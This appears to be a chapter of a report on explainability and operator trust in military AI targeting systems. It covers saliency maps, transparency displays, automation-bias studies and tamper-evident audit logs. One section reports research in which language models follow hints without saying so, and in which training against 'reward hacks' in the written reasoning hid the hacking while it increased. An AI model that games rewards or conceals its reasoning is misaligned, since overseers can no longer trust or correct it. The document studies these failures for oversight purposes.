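The software can display its other leading labels using the same scores, for example "launcher 55%, water truck 40%, other 5%". The analyst then knows what to look for in the video. The list shows only that the model scored those labels closely, and it cannot include a type of vehicle that the model never learned. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of labels large enough to contain the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases. A set containing both "launcher" and "water truck" is a clear warning. But the 90 percent is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones engineers used to set up the method.

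A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image to show which parts most influenced the label. One way to make it is to cover small patches of the image in turn and record how far the score drops. Another is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Either method can reveal an obvious fault. If the bright area lies on the road or on a date stamp in the corner, the model has learned to rely on something other than the launcher's appearance.

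A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used as evidence, but not what the model identified there. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a system produced two heat maps for one picture of a dog. One showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute, but the two maps looked very similar. Likewise, a bright patch over the back of a truck doesn't show whether the model identified a water tank or launch tubes.

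Some saliency maps depend little on what the model has learned. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained models' weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced much the same picture, apparently because they were mostly picking out edges in the image. An analyst using such a method would see a neat outline of a truck whether or not the model had learned to recognise trucks.

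The software finds similar past cases by converting each image into a list of numbers inside the model and retrieving the stored images whose lists are closest. The results show which images the model treats as alike. Their value as evidence depends on who confirmed the old labels and how. If earlier analysts accepted five detections without checking them, the five "confirmed launchers" shown beside the new truck may all repeat the same mistake.

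Similarity can also mislead because small differences can matter a lot. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) describes planning methods that assume small changes in input lead to small changes in outcome, and warns that military operations often don't work like that. The same goes for comparing trucks, since a short row of tubes may be the only visible difference between a launcher and a tanker.

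### Known limits and written rationales

The software can warn an analyst about known limits by comparing the drone's position, the light and the type of sensor with the conditions that testers covered, and displaying a message such as "not tested over towns". It can also measure how far a new image lies from the training data. Neither warning proves that the label is wrong. The first means only that test evidence is lacking for those conditions, and the second may miss a strange object that resembles the training data. But a message about untested conditions could reach the analyst even if an officer had cut the same warning from a summary of the test report. The software has to show it selectively, because analysts who see it on every image will soon stop reading it.

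A system can produce a written rationale from a template. If it used fixed rules to label a vehicle "hostile", it can list the rules that applied: "within 2 km of a known launch site; no friendly units reported nearby". This list is a reliable account of that step, but the launch site record may be out of date, and the rules cannot explain why the image model detected a launcher. A language model can write a smoother and fuller rationale, but that rationale may not describe how the system reached its answer.

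### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to help designers decide what to put on a screen. They use "agent" to mean a robot or software that acts or plans with some independence. They adapted the model from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

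Suppose a planning system proposes sending a drone to take a second look at the truck. The operator's screen could cover the three levels like this:

| SAT level | What the operator can learn | Example on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic information | The drone's state and goal, and what it is about to do | Position, speed and fuel; the goal "second look at vehicle"; a dashed route that turns solid once the operator approves it |
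| 2. Reasoning | Why the system chose this plan, and what limited the choice | A shaded no-fly zone that the route avoids; a large icon for the drone that can arrive soonest; a faded icon for one without a suitable camera |
| 3. Projection | What the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Arrival in six minutes; fuel left on return; a band around the route that widens with uncertainty; a note that the weather report is three hours old |

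Level 2 is useful here because, without the faded icon, the operator might see that another drone was closer to the truck and override the plan, not knowing that the closer drone had no suitable camera.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also note that more information usually means more reading. One design they review combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon, so operators would have had to learn many combinations, some almost identical.

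The SAT model is meant to produce calibrated trust, and its designers do not expect trust to rise every time a system reveals more. Experiments on these displays have had mixed results. In one, operators did worse when a screen also showed the age of a report, possibly because they found the age hard to interpret. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes that experiment and extends the model so that information flows both ways. For example, if the planner shows that it is avoiding a no-fly zone, an operator who knows that the restriction was lifted an hour ago can tell it to ignore the zone.

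Other work on drones also aims for explanations the operator can act on. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) proposes that a drone's explanation include what it knew at the time, what it decided and why. An operator who disagrees could watch the drone more closely, reduce its autonomy for a while or have engineers retrain its vision model later. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), the Drone Response system puts a coloured token for each aircraft on a diagram of possible tasks, so the operator can see that one is searching while another is returning. This is level 1 information, and it is relatively easy to get right because the software only has to report each drone's current task.

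Level 2, the system's reasoning, is harder to show accurately. The SAT model sets out which information a screen should contain, but a screen can follow the model and still show false information. A planner built on explicit rules can report the rule that excluded a drone, but if a neural network excluded it, somebody first has to work out why.

### Whether the explanation matches the computation

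An explanation has fidelity if it reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers who study language models usually call this faithfulness. A persuasive explanation may lack fidelity, and an operator can rarely tell by reading it. If a system labels a truck "hostile because of the launch tubes", the explanation sounds equally reasonable whether the model used the tubes or the shadow beneath the truck.

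Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one common test, researchers hide a hint in the prompt and check whether the model changes its answer to match and, if it does, whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such studies and reports that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. In one of them, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it used one.

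The same thing could happen at a targeting desk. Suppose a language model receives a description of the video and a note from the previous shift, "possible launch site". It answers "hostile" because of the note but writes a paragraph about the truck's length and shape. The analyst now seems to have two independent reasons for suspicion, the note and the truck's appearance, but the note is the only one.

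*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when some of it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. The paper calls reasoning *sufficient* if it contains the information needed for the answer, and *necessary* if the model actually uses it. A paragraph about launch tubes could easily be sufficient, since anyone who read it would conclude "launcher", but it would not be necessary if the model reached its answer without using it.

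Testers can look for shortcuts by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes with it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent, describes another test, which changes the facts presented as decisive in the reasoning. If the model wrote that the tubes were decisive, removing them from the picture should change the label. If the label stays the same, the rationale was wrong about what determined it.

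*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes another approach, comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal states as the text develops. It finds signs of faithfulness in how meaning moves through the network's layers, not in any single layer. A ministry could use this method only if its supplier gave it access to those internal states. The tests that change inputs need less access, so a buyer can run many of them on a model it only rents.

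*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that a model's chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes go on "reasoning" long after settling on an answer. A rationale for a complicated supply plan, where the model has to work through the steps, therefore probably deserves more trust than one for a label that a vision model can produce without them. But testers would have to check each case, because faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, as *Lie to Me* (2026) reports from earlier research.

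Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, wording about such hacks fell by 61 percent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

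*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reporting that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The drop in wording therefore did not mean that the model had stopped cheating. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

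Defence buyers could create the same problem by accident. A ministry might complain that a model's rationales sound hesitant, and its supplier might train the model to write more decisively. The model would then stop writing phrases such as "this could be a tanker", but would still confuse tankers with launchers just as often. It is safer to reward the model for correct labels and not to reward or penalise its reasoning.

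Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. An operator cannot read the reasoning a model does this way.

### Does an operator need an explanation?

DARPA announced a research programme called Explainable AI in 2016, and the Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as a factor in responsible military use of AI. Wood, a philosopher, accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but doubts that they help people in combat much.

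Many autonomous weapons, he points out, use little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and its crew needs to know when it will work rather than why it makes its choices. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If engineers explained its behaviour in advance, they would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition it might meet, and the list would be either too long to use or incomplete.

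With supervised systems, by contrast, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors that may have caused an error, while a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training to understand. Wood also fears that explanations could make forces careless. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

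Wood would rather have operators who know one system very well, as a handler knows a dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which one means Buddy has found food. A stranger with a written guide would struggle to do the same, and an expert in animal psychology would probably predict Buddy's behaviour less well than Wood does. On this view, an operator needs to predict how a system will behave, and long practice with it helps more than an explanation of its reasons.

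The comparison between analysts and dog handlers has limits. A handler sees at once whether the dog has found food, but an analyst may never learn whether the truck was a launcher, and so may become more confident with practice without becoming more skilled. A software update can also change a system's behaviour overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets even if they miss real ones. If a force lowers its alert threshold to find more launchers, its analysts will need more help to spot mistakes.

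Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue that using AI responsibly and effectively depends on understanding how the system was designed, developed and deployed. They think companies either fail to make advanced methods explainable or keep them secret to protect a commercial advantage. They suggest that trusted government partners could inspect systems under strict contracts while the systems stay closed to the wider market. They also want armed forces to build their own expertise. This would benefit centres like theirs, but a ministry would probably need people who understand a model in order to inspect it.

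Neither article tests its claims with an experiment. They disagree less than their titles suggest, because the inspectors Lindelauf and Meerveld have in mind are similar to the designers and troubleshooters Wood expects to benefit. Lindelauf and Meerveld themselves warn that explanations of object detection often get worse when conditions change, which is when an analyst would most want them. They leave open what kind of explanation an operator or commander needs.

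Wood is probably right about heat maps and paragraphs of reasoning when an analyst has only 20 seconds. But an operator can use a good deal of information that doesn't explain the model. Wood cites the *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, as a failure of teamwork between people and machines rather than of explanation. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. They had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether it was climbing or descending. An arrow showing the direction might have helped, though it would not have explained anything about the ship's computers. At the targeting desk, the equivalent information is the original frames, the age of each report, error rates for that terrain and a warning when the drone leaves the area that testers covered.

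Commanders and testers usually have more time, so they can make better use of alternatives, past cases and rationales, if someone has checked that the rationales are faithful. A rule that merely requires every system to be "explainable" would not ensure this check, because a supplier could comply by adding a heat map to every screen, even the kind that looks much the same when the model's weights are random.

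## How transparency changes operators' trust

An on-screen explanation may lead an analyst to trust targeting software more without making them better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Most studies measure only one or two of three separate things: what operators say about a system, what they do with its output, and how well the mission goes.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

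Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Testers can calculate these rates only if they know which recommendations were right.

In a hypothetical test, software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. Of its 1,000 recommendations, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. An operator who rejects a recommendation gives the opposite answer, so rejecting a wrong one leads to a correct decision. The testers run the test twice, first showing operators only the software's answers and then adding explanations.

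| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 88.5% |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong recommendation costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 480 | 745 |

Accuracy rose because right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones nine to one, so operators accepted 135 more right recommendations and only 40 more wrong ones. But operators who accepted every recommendation would be correct 90 percent of the time, which beats both results in the table. Before the explanations, operators accepted 80 percent of right recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. Afterwards they accepted more of both, but the gap fell to 25 points, which means they had become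 worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

The explanations did harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it probably would be for a strike near houses. For a ship's crew deciding whether a radar contact is an incoming missile, rejecting a right warning may be the worse mistake. If it is ten times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the same explanations are a great improvement, cutting the weighted total of mistakes from 1,830 to 520.

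### Managing uncrewed vehicles

The most encouraging results come from tests of the three-level transparency model that Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles from a computer. Software recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

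As transparency increased, participants performed better, reported more trust and found the system more usable. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload. Earlier research had found that the benefits of transparency came with extra work and slower responses for operators.

The task suited explanations well because participants could check the software's reasons against the commander's intent. An analyst looking at a blurred truck may have no second source. The software was also wrong in three of every eight cases, which gives people a much stronger reason to check than an error rate of one in a hundred would. Because the error rate was the same at every level of transparency, the rise in stated trust does not by itself show that trust was better calibrated.

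*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that, in later tests of the model, operators found an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A ministry that chose displays by user ratings might have removed the uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. According to *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers a vehicle-management system and a robot that accompanies infantry, users calibrated their trust better as transparency increased.

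More information about the software's reasoning did not always help operators. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), by Julia Wright and colleagues, describes an experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and rerouted it with help from software that was right about two-thirds of the time. Each participant saw no reasoning, some reasoning, or more detailed reasoning that included the age of each report. Those who saw some reasoning performed best and showed less automation bias than those who saw none. With the more detailed reasoning, performance fell and automation bias rose again.

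There is limited evidence for a general rule about how transparency affects operators' trust. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. Those studies used simulated software, so the researchers could make its explanations accurate. A language model's rationale may be false, so it may not help operators in the same way.

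### Missing a mistake in plain view

Even an accurate explanation can distract people from an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

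In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary apartments they followed those prices no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's prices for the last two apartments.

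Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and two later experiments support this. In one, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among people who read a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

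Both remedies could work at a targeting desk. The analyst could label the truck before seeing the software's label, or the screen could show a warning that the image is unlike the test images. An analyst with 20 seconds does not have time for the first, and the second will miss some unusual images. The participants were members of the public pricing homes, so the size of the effect may differ for analysts, but there is no obvious reason why a crowded screen would not affect them too.

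### Automation bias in nine countries

Transparency can also mean telling operators how thoroughly a system has been tested. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined this in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was also described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it.

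Horowitz and Kahn recorded how often people changed their answers. This measures how much the advice influenced people, not over-reliance, because some suggestions were right. After advice from AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

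If the same curve applied to training, a one-day course on AI might make soldiers rely on it more, and only longer study would make them more careful. The survey cannot establish this because it compared different people rather than following the same people through a course.

People also took account of their own skill. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after more than 25 percent of AI suggestions, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing mattered less. It raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points and had the most influence on people who already trusted AI. Horowitz and Kahn collected these answers in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot.

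### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
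| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed its wrong advice less than half as often. A questionnaire alone would have missed the difference. (The paper also gives rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent, but these are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right.)

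Training may explain the cadets' result, since West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. But people were not assigned to West Point at random, so other differences between the cadets and the public sample could also explain it. The public sample answered three years earlier, came from nine countries and did little better than guessing when practising the task, which gave them a good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for nationality or year. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

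Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful because, for the cadets, it rests on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it.

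The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 percent of suggestions from advisers described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent for those described as still in testing. Among the public the difference was negligible. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, suggestions were right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets responded sensibly to an unfounded claim, and a supplier's assurance could influence them in the same way unless they could see the test results.

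A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), had military personnel use a close copy of a real targeting system. Its two experiments, published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, involved 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

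This is some of the most relevant evidence on the subject, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the software recommends. It does not settle whether explanations make targeting more accurate. In the invented test above, aversion also fell, with operators rejecting 5 percent of correct recommendations instead of 20 percent, but over-reliance more than doubled. A soldier who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may also fully believe the software's identification of the target. The law of war requires refusal when the expected civilian harm would be excessive, so a lower refusal rate is not always an improvement.

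Experience affects how people respond to explanations too. In a controlled study by the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system gave more explainable recommendations, but they were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the system presented them differently each time. This should worry designers, because a change in presentation is not evidence that a recommendation is correct.

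### Time pressure and trust after an error

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds, they had less time or saw less of the aircraft, so the result does not separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor visibility. Relying on the advice makes sense when a person can see little, but it also means that nobody can catch the AI's mistakes.

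High reliability creates a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has learned that checking wastes time. Users of more reliable software also get less practice at catching its errors.

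People may overreact when they see an algorithm make an error. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people were less likely to choose an algorithm over a human forecaster after watching the algorithm make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Seeing one mistake about a water truck could likewise make a whole shift reluctant to use a useful detector.

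Explaining why an automated system makes mistakes can restore operators' trust in it, even when that trust is undeserved. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its opinion. After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. A unit that tells its analysts that the software confuses tankers with launchers should therefore also tell them how often this happens.

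Training can deliberately include failures of an automated aid. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 people in a simulated process-control task. Those who had met rare failures of the aid in training later checked more information before accepting its advice, though still not always enough. The experiment was small, but it supports the cheap and practical measure of putting known errors into an analyst's practice cases and showing the analyst afterwards which ones they missed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, including the Patriot, to argue that organisations need to combine such training with better design and procedures.

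### Pilots and the ground

Laboratory participants risk nothing if they trust the wrong machine. But F-16 pilots have flown since 2014 with the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which can override them to prevent a crash.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on three things: it almost never intervened unnecessarily, it flew a recovery much like the one a pilot would choose, and training let pilots verify its reliability. Nhut Ho and colleagues then interviewed operational pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Most trusted the system, largely because it had saved lives, but kept what Ho and colleagues call a healthy scepticism. When it went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware.

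In the interviews, Ho and colleagues also found that transparency might have a side effect. The display could warn pilots that the system was about to act, and this cue might change how they flew. A pilot who can see exactly how much margin remains may use more of it and fly closer to the ground. The warning would then raise both trust and reliance, but the lower flying would offset part of the safety benefit.

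These studies measure what pilots said, and the system gives them no recommendations to accept or reject. The evidence on outcomes is unusually clear, however. Cockpit video released in 2016 shows the system recovering the aircraft of a trainee who had blacked out. Crashes are easy to verify, and pilots usually know at once whether an intervention was necessary. Analysts often lack such feedback. The system is also conventional software that deals with one well-understood hazard.

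None of the experiments on decision support measured the outcomes of real missions. Better reliance may not lead to better outcomes because, as an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, these systems affect how people respond to recommendations but also let forces find and attack more targets, and do so faster. Suppose 10 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and training cuts the share of these that analysts accept from 30 to 15 percent. If the software also lets the unit process 4,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, the analysts will accept 60 wrong recommendations instead of 30, even though each analyst is more careful than before.

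### Whether oversight rules change trust

Soldiers' trust can depend on information about a system, and might also depend on rules about who supervises its use. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, he asked them to judge hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, so that he could estimate the effect of each feature. The features concerned how forces would use a system, what its use would lead to and who would oversee it.

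*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) focuses on AI that supports strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. Officers trusted this AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and left humans some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Oversight, particularly international oversight, also raised their trust, and officers who favoured approval by Congress trusted the AI more.

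This is direct evidence that soldiers do not necessarily see accountability as an obstacle. But the officers were responding to a description, and nobody was observed using a system. A rule that existed only on paper might have raised their trust as much as an inspectorate with real powers. Cadets seem to hold a similar mix of attitudes. Kahn and colleagues describe earlier research by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how it should be used and overseen.

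Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. But officers can approve systems that they do not trust, as Lushenko (2023) points out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. He considers this a serious problem, and it also means that adopting a system does not prove that officers trust it.

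### Humans as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood, who doubts that explanations help much in combat, has since developed his comparison with dog handling into a proposal. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as its handlers and not as its users. They would build their trust on familiarity in four stages:

1. During design, engineers could add explanations where these help, but handlers would not need to know the system's inner workings.
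2. During training, handlers would work with the system as it learns, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it.
3. In the field, they would decide when it is safe to "take off the leash", refuse when it is not and answer for the result.
4. Afterwards, they would help technicians to find faults and have a say in retraining.

Following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood also separates trust in a system's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere). A drone that hits every vehicle it aims at but takes no account of nearby civilians deserves performance trust but not moral trust. A peacekeeping force and an army in a major war could reasonably judge the same drone differently.

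Some evidence fits the proposal. F-16 pilots came to trust the collision-avoidance system through demonstrations and its record, and people who saw the aid fail in training checked it more carefully. But no study has yet tested the whole proposal. The West Point cadets had studied AI in general but had not used the experiment's adviser for long. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a handler with a little experience might rely on the machine more than a complete beginner would.

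Familiarity may also fail to reveal rare errors. If the software fails on one type of truck, and that type turns up once in 500 cases, a handler who trains on 200 cases has a 67 percent chance of never seeing the failure, but would still grow more confident. The handler's instincts, like the system, would also come from peacetime conditions, which may not resemble war. Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that, for AI in general, it is easy to demonstrate almost anything under ideal conditions, and systems that work in peacetime tests may not be robust in combat.

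There are also practical obstacles. An analyst cannot be present while a developer trains a commercial language model. Handlers also change jobs, and a gut feeling is hard to write down for a successor or an investigator. Wood recognises that machines differ from dogs in other ways, since a fault can spread through a whole network of them and soldiers may grow too attached. He recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He therefore proposes pairing the handler with the AI program and treating the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

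Wood believes that handlers would close the responsibility gap, since they would answer for the machine as a dog handler answers for a dog. That is fair only if the handler has enough time, information and authority to refuse. A junior analyst who is called a handler but given a quota and 20 seconds per target would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

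Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, offer a different model for forces in which one person directs many machines. They start from mission command, in which a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose their methods. This approach requires less detailed knowledge of each machine, but it depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. They accept that machines can satisfy some principles of mission command only in certain contexts.

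Wood calls his proposal a sketch. He concedes that explanations could either improve handlers' judgement or give them a false sense of security, and says that only thorough research on real teams can show which. An armed force could run such a trial with its own analysts, giving some crews long joint training, some explanations, some both and some neither. The testers would show the crews images that none of them had seen, count the wrong recommendations each crew accepted and the right ones it rejected, and repeat the count after the next software update.

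## Records, incident reports and investigations

After a real strike, investigators have to work out which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, which testers in a trial already know. They rely on whatever records survive and on people who may fear for their careers. A well-designed log improves the records, and a promise of confidentiality can make people more willing to talk.

### What a log has to hold

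Most software already keeps some kind of log, but engineers design these to trace crashes and slow connections. An entry such as "14:02:34, target approved, user 17" tells an investigator whom to question about the water-truck strike and almost nothing about what to ask. A usable audit log would look more like this:

| Field | Entry for the truck | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
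| Version | Detector 4.2; alert threshold 80%; a fingerprint of the weights | Whether testers had cleared this version, and for which terrain |
| Inputs | 56 video frames with place and time; the edition of the intelligence database in use | Whether the data were old or poor |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher" 87%, "water truck" 11% | How close the second label came |
| Display | Label and score; second label hidden; warning "not tested over towns" | What the analyst could have known |
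| Human action | Opened two frames, pressed "accept" | How much of the evidence the analyst called up |
| Times | Label 14:02:20; accepted 14:02:34; strike approved 14:09:10 | How long each person had |
| Overrides | Shift supervisor dismissed the terrain warning; reason given, "urgent" | Who set a safeguard aside, and why |

The easiest field to forget is the one that records what the screen displayed. In this example, the software calculated an 11 percent chance that the object was a water truck but did not show this to the analyst. An investigator who had only the output record might conclude that the analyst had ignored the alternative. A record of the screen protects the analyst from that accusation.

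Timestamps are only as accurate as the clocks that produce them. If the drone's clock runs ten seconds ahead of the workstation's, a label that appeared five seconds before the analyst clicked will seem to have appeared five seconds after. The system has to synchronise its clocks or record the difference between them.

Even a complete log is weak evidence that an analyst was paying attention. It can show that a frame was open for 14 seconds, but not that the analyst was looking at it. Analysts who know their checks are timed may also leave a frame open long enough to seem careful before they click. If a language model wrote a rationale, the log should keep it as an output, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

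### Hash chains

Whoever runs a log can usually edit it, and after a bad strike several people might want to. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct two files that produce the same one. Each entry's hash covers both the previous hash and the new record:

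*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.

Suppose an officer changes record 500 from "warning dismissed" to "no warning shown". Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the record no longer matches its stored hash. Deleting a record from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also causes a mismatch.

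But an officer who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from record 500 onwards. A laptop can do this in moments, and the forged chain will be consistent. Detecting the forgery requires a copy of a later hash, kept where the officer cannot reach it. If the unit sends its latest hash to an inspector's office every hour, the officer can rewrite only the records made after the last delivery without being detected. The copy also shows whether someone has deleted records made before that delivery from the end of the log. A hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the records, so even a body without security clearances could keep it.

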